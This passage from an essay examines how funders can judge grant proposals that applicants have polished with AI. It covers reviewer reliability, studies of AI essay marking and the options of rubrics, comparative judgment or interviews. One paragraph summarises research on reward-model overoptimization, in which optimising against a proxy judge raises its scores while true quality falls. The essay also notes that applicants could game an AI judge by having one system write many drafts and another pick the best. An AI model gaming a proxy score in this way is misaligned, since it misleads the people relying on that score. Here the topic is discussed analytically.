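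Panelists who made the final recommendations agreed more, with a correlation of 0.38 between their initial scores. They judged only proposals that had already done well, which normally makes agreement harder. But they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, so some of their agreement may have come from reading the same reviews.

The researchers also had six AI models score the proposals. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each one ten times with varied instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. These averages correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores and at 0.14 with individual panel members'. In 57% to 61% of pairs of proposals, the model picked the one that reviewers preferred on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger model with the full text might do better, since Gemma is fairly small, which let it run inside the funder's secure system, and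 was given only two sections of each proposal.

To see what a correlation of 0.24 means for a funder, suppose that whatever reviewers agree on is the proposal's quality. Then 24% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects quality, and the rest is disagreement. If r is the correlation between two reviewers, the reliability of an average of k reviewers is:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

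Three reviewers give a reliability of 0.49, and reaching 0.80 would take 13 reviewers. Suppose AI polishing halves the visible differences in quality while reviewers disagree as much as before.

| Three reviewers per proposal | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average score | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Chance that the better of two proposals, one standard deviation apart in quality, scores higher | 75% | 63% |

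The halving is an assumption, but the starting point comes from real reviews. A funder choosing among polished proposals should therefore put little weight on small score differences, whether or not its reviewers use a rubric.

More reviewers would not settle every disagreement. Thelwall and colleagues point out that in a field with competing schools of thought, a proposal's score may depend on whether it fits the reviewer's beliefs. Reviewers from different schools disagree about what good research is, so their scores differ even if they all read carefully.

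### Can overall judgment become a target?

Applicants can learn what judges tend to like without a list of criteria. *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays* (De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues, May 2025) stated that nobody had yet studied comparative judgment of machine-written essays. Evidence on other kinds of AI-written work has since appeared.

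For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 contract law professors to answer questions that students typically ask in office hours. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred AI answers to professor-written ones about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

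Style may explain some of this. Longer answers won more often, while answers that scored higher on a standard measure of readability won less often. But the AI answers won more often than their length, structure, tone and other measurable features predicted, so the professors were probably responding to content as well. Better content helps a student who needs an explanation, but a funder also needs to know whether the applicant understands the proposal. A holistic judge may rightly prefer an AI-written proposal and still not know this.

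The evidence that AI judges reward style is stronger. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a 2026 study in which three leading models marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays. Unlike human examiners, the models gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. They also used a narrower range of marks, giving an essay worth 75 several points less than human examiners did and an essay worth 50 several points more. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* reports the same narrowing. In the Cambridge study, the models' marks were much closer to one another's than to the examiners', so a panel of different models would probably have had the same biases.

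AI may do better when it compares essays than when it marks them one at a time. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that its AI judges agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers, about as often as teachers usually agree with one another. The assessment covered about 70,000 pieces of writing by students in the first three years of secondary school. But these are the company's own figures, and nothing suggests the students were writing to please an AI judge. One reader asked whether the company had tested its judges on people who knew AI would mark their work and tried to trick it. The article reports no such test. ETS's evidence for its e-rater program had the same gap.

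Pooling more judgments makes scores more precise but does not remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose two essays are equally good, but judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model puts the longer essay about 0.41 points ahead. Scores on this scale typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5, according to Jones and Davies, so the lead is 0.16 standard deviations, the same as the average effect Becker found for SAT mathematics coaching.

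AI developers had this problem before they began training models with rubrics. They trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer overall, then trained a chatbot to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. When they optimized answers against a smaller model, its scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

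The more recent results described earlier fit this pattern. Quality can also rise and then fall when a system picks the highest-scoring of many answers, and Rezaei and colleagues' gain from human-written rubrics vanished after an adjustment for length. So an overall preference is also a proxy score. An applicant can exploit it without seeing any criteria by having a chatbot write 20 drafts and a second AI system pick the best.

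Human judges may be harder to exploit, partly because they disagree. An applicant who tailors a proposal to one reviewer's taste gains little if the next reviewer wants something else. Human judges' inconsistency makes selection less accurate, but it also makes them harder to predict. Applicants can more easily learn what an AI judge rewards if it gives nearly the same answer every time.

### Combining a rubric with overall judgment

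A funder could publish a rubric as a minimum standard, then use overall judgment or interviews to choose among the proposals that meet it. The rubric would cover what a list can describe well, such as eligible costs, a plan for protecting data and enough detail to assess the method. Applicants would know what they had to include, and further tailoring to the rubric would not improve their chances. But AI would help almost everyone meet the minimum, so the funder could not rely on the rubric to reduce the number of proposals.

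The second stage could take a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose 100 proposals pass, and each takes an hour to read. If each appears in 20 pairs, the panel has to make 1,000 comparisons, which would take 2,000 hours if reviewers read both proposals afresh every time. It would be faster to have each reviewer read ten proposals and rank them. If three reviewers read each proposal, the reading takes 300 hours, the same as three ordinary reviews per proposal.

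The funder must also be able to explain its decisions. Walland and Benton's instructions told comparative judges that "you do not need to provide any explanation or justification for your decisions", but a public funder would find it hard to give a rejected applicant no explanation. It could ask reviewers to record their reasons, though De Vrindt and colleagues warn that extensive comments take time and may push judges back toward analytic scoring. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform comparisons without adding up its points. Another compromise is levels-only marking by three people, which records how the proposal did on each criterion.

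Reviewers who judge a proposal as a whole may also rely more on the applicant's reputation, which some researchers want. Trattner and LaRosa discuss a proposal by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon to give more weight to investigators, their teams and their research programs, with safeguards such as ring-fenced funding for people the change might disadvantage. A history of finished projects is hard to fake with a chatbot, but talented newcomers do not have one.

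Interviews are better at showing whether applicants understand what they submitted. A funder with 20 grants could interview the top 40 applicants, which would take about 120 hours at the three hours per applicant assumed earlier. A confident speaker may sway interviewers, just as fluent prose sways readers, so interviewers should agree beforehand on what a good answer must contain. If some applicants are still too close to separate, the funder could choose among them at random, which tailoring can't influence. Some funders already do this with proposals that pass a quality threshold.
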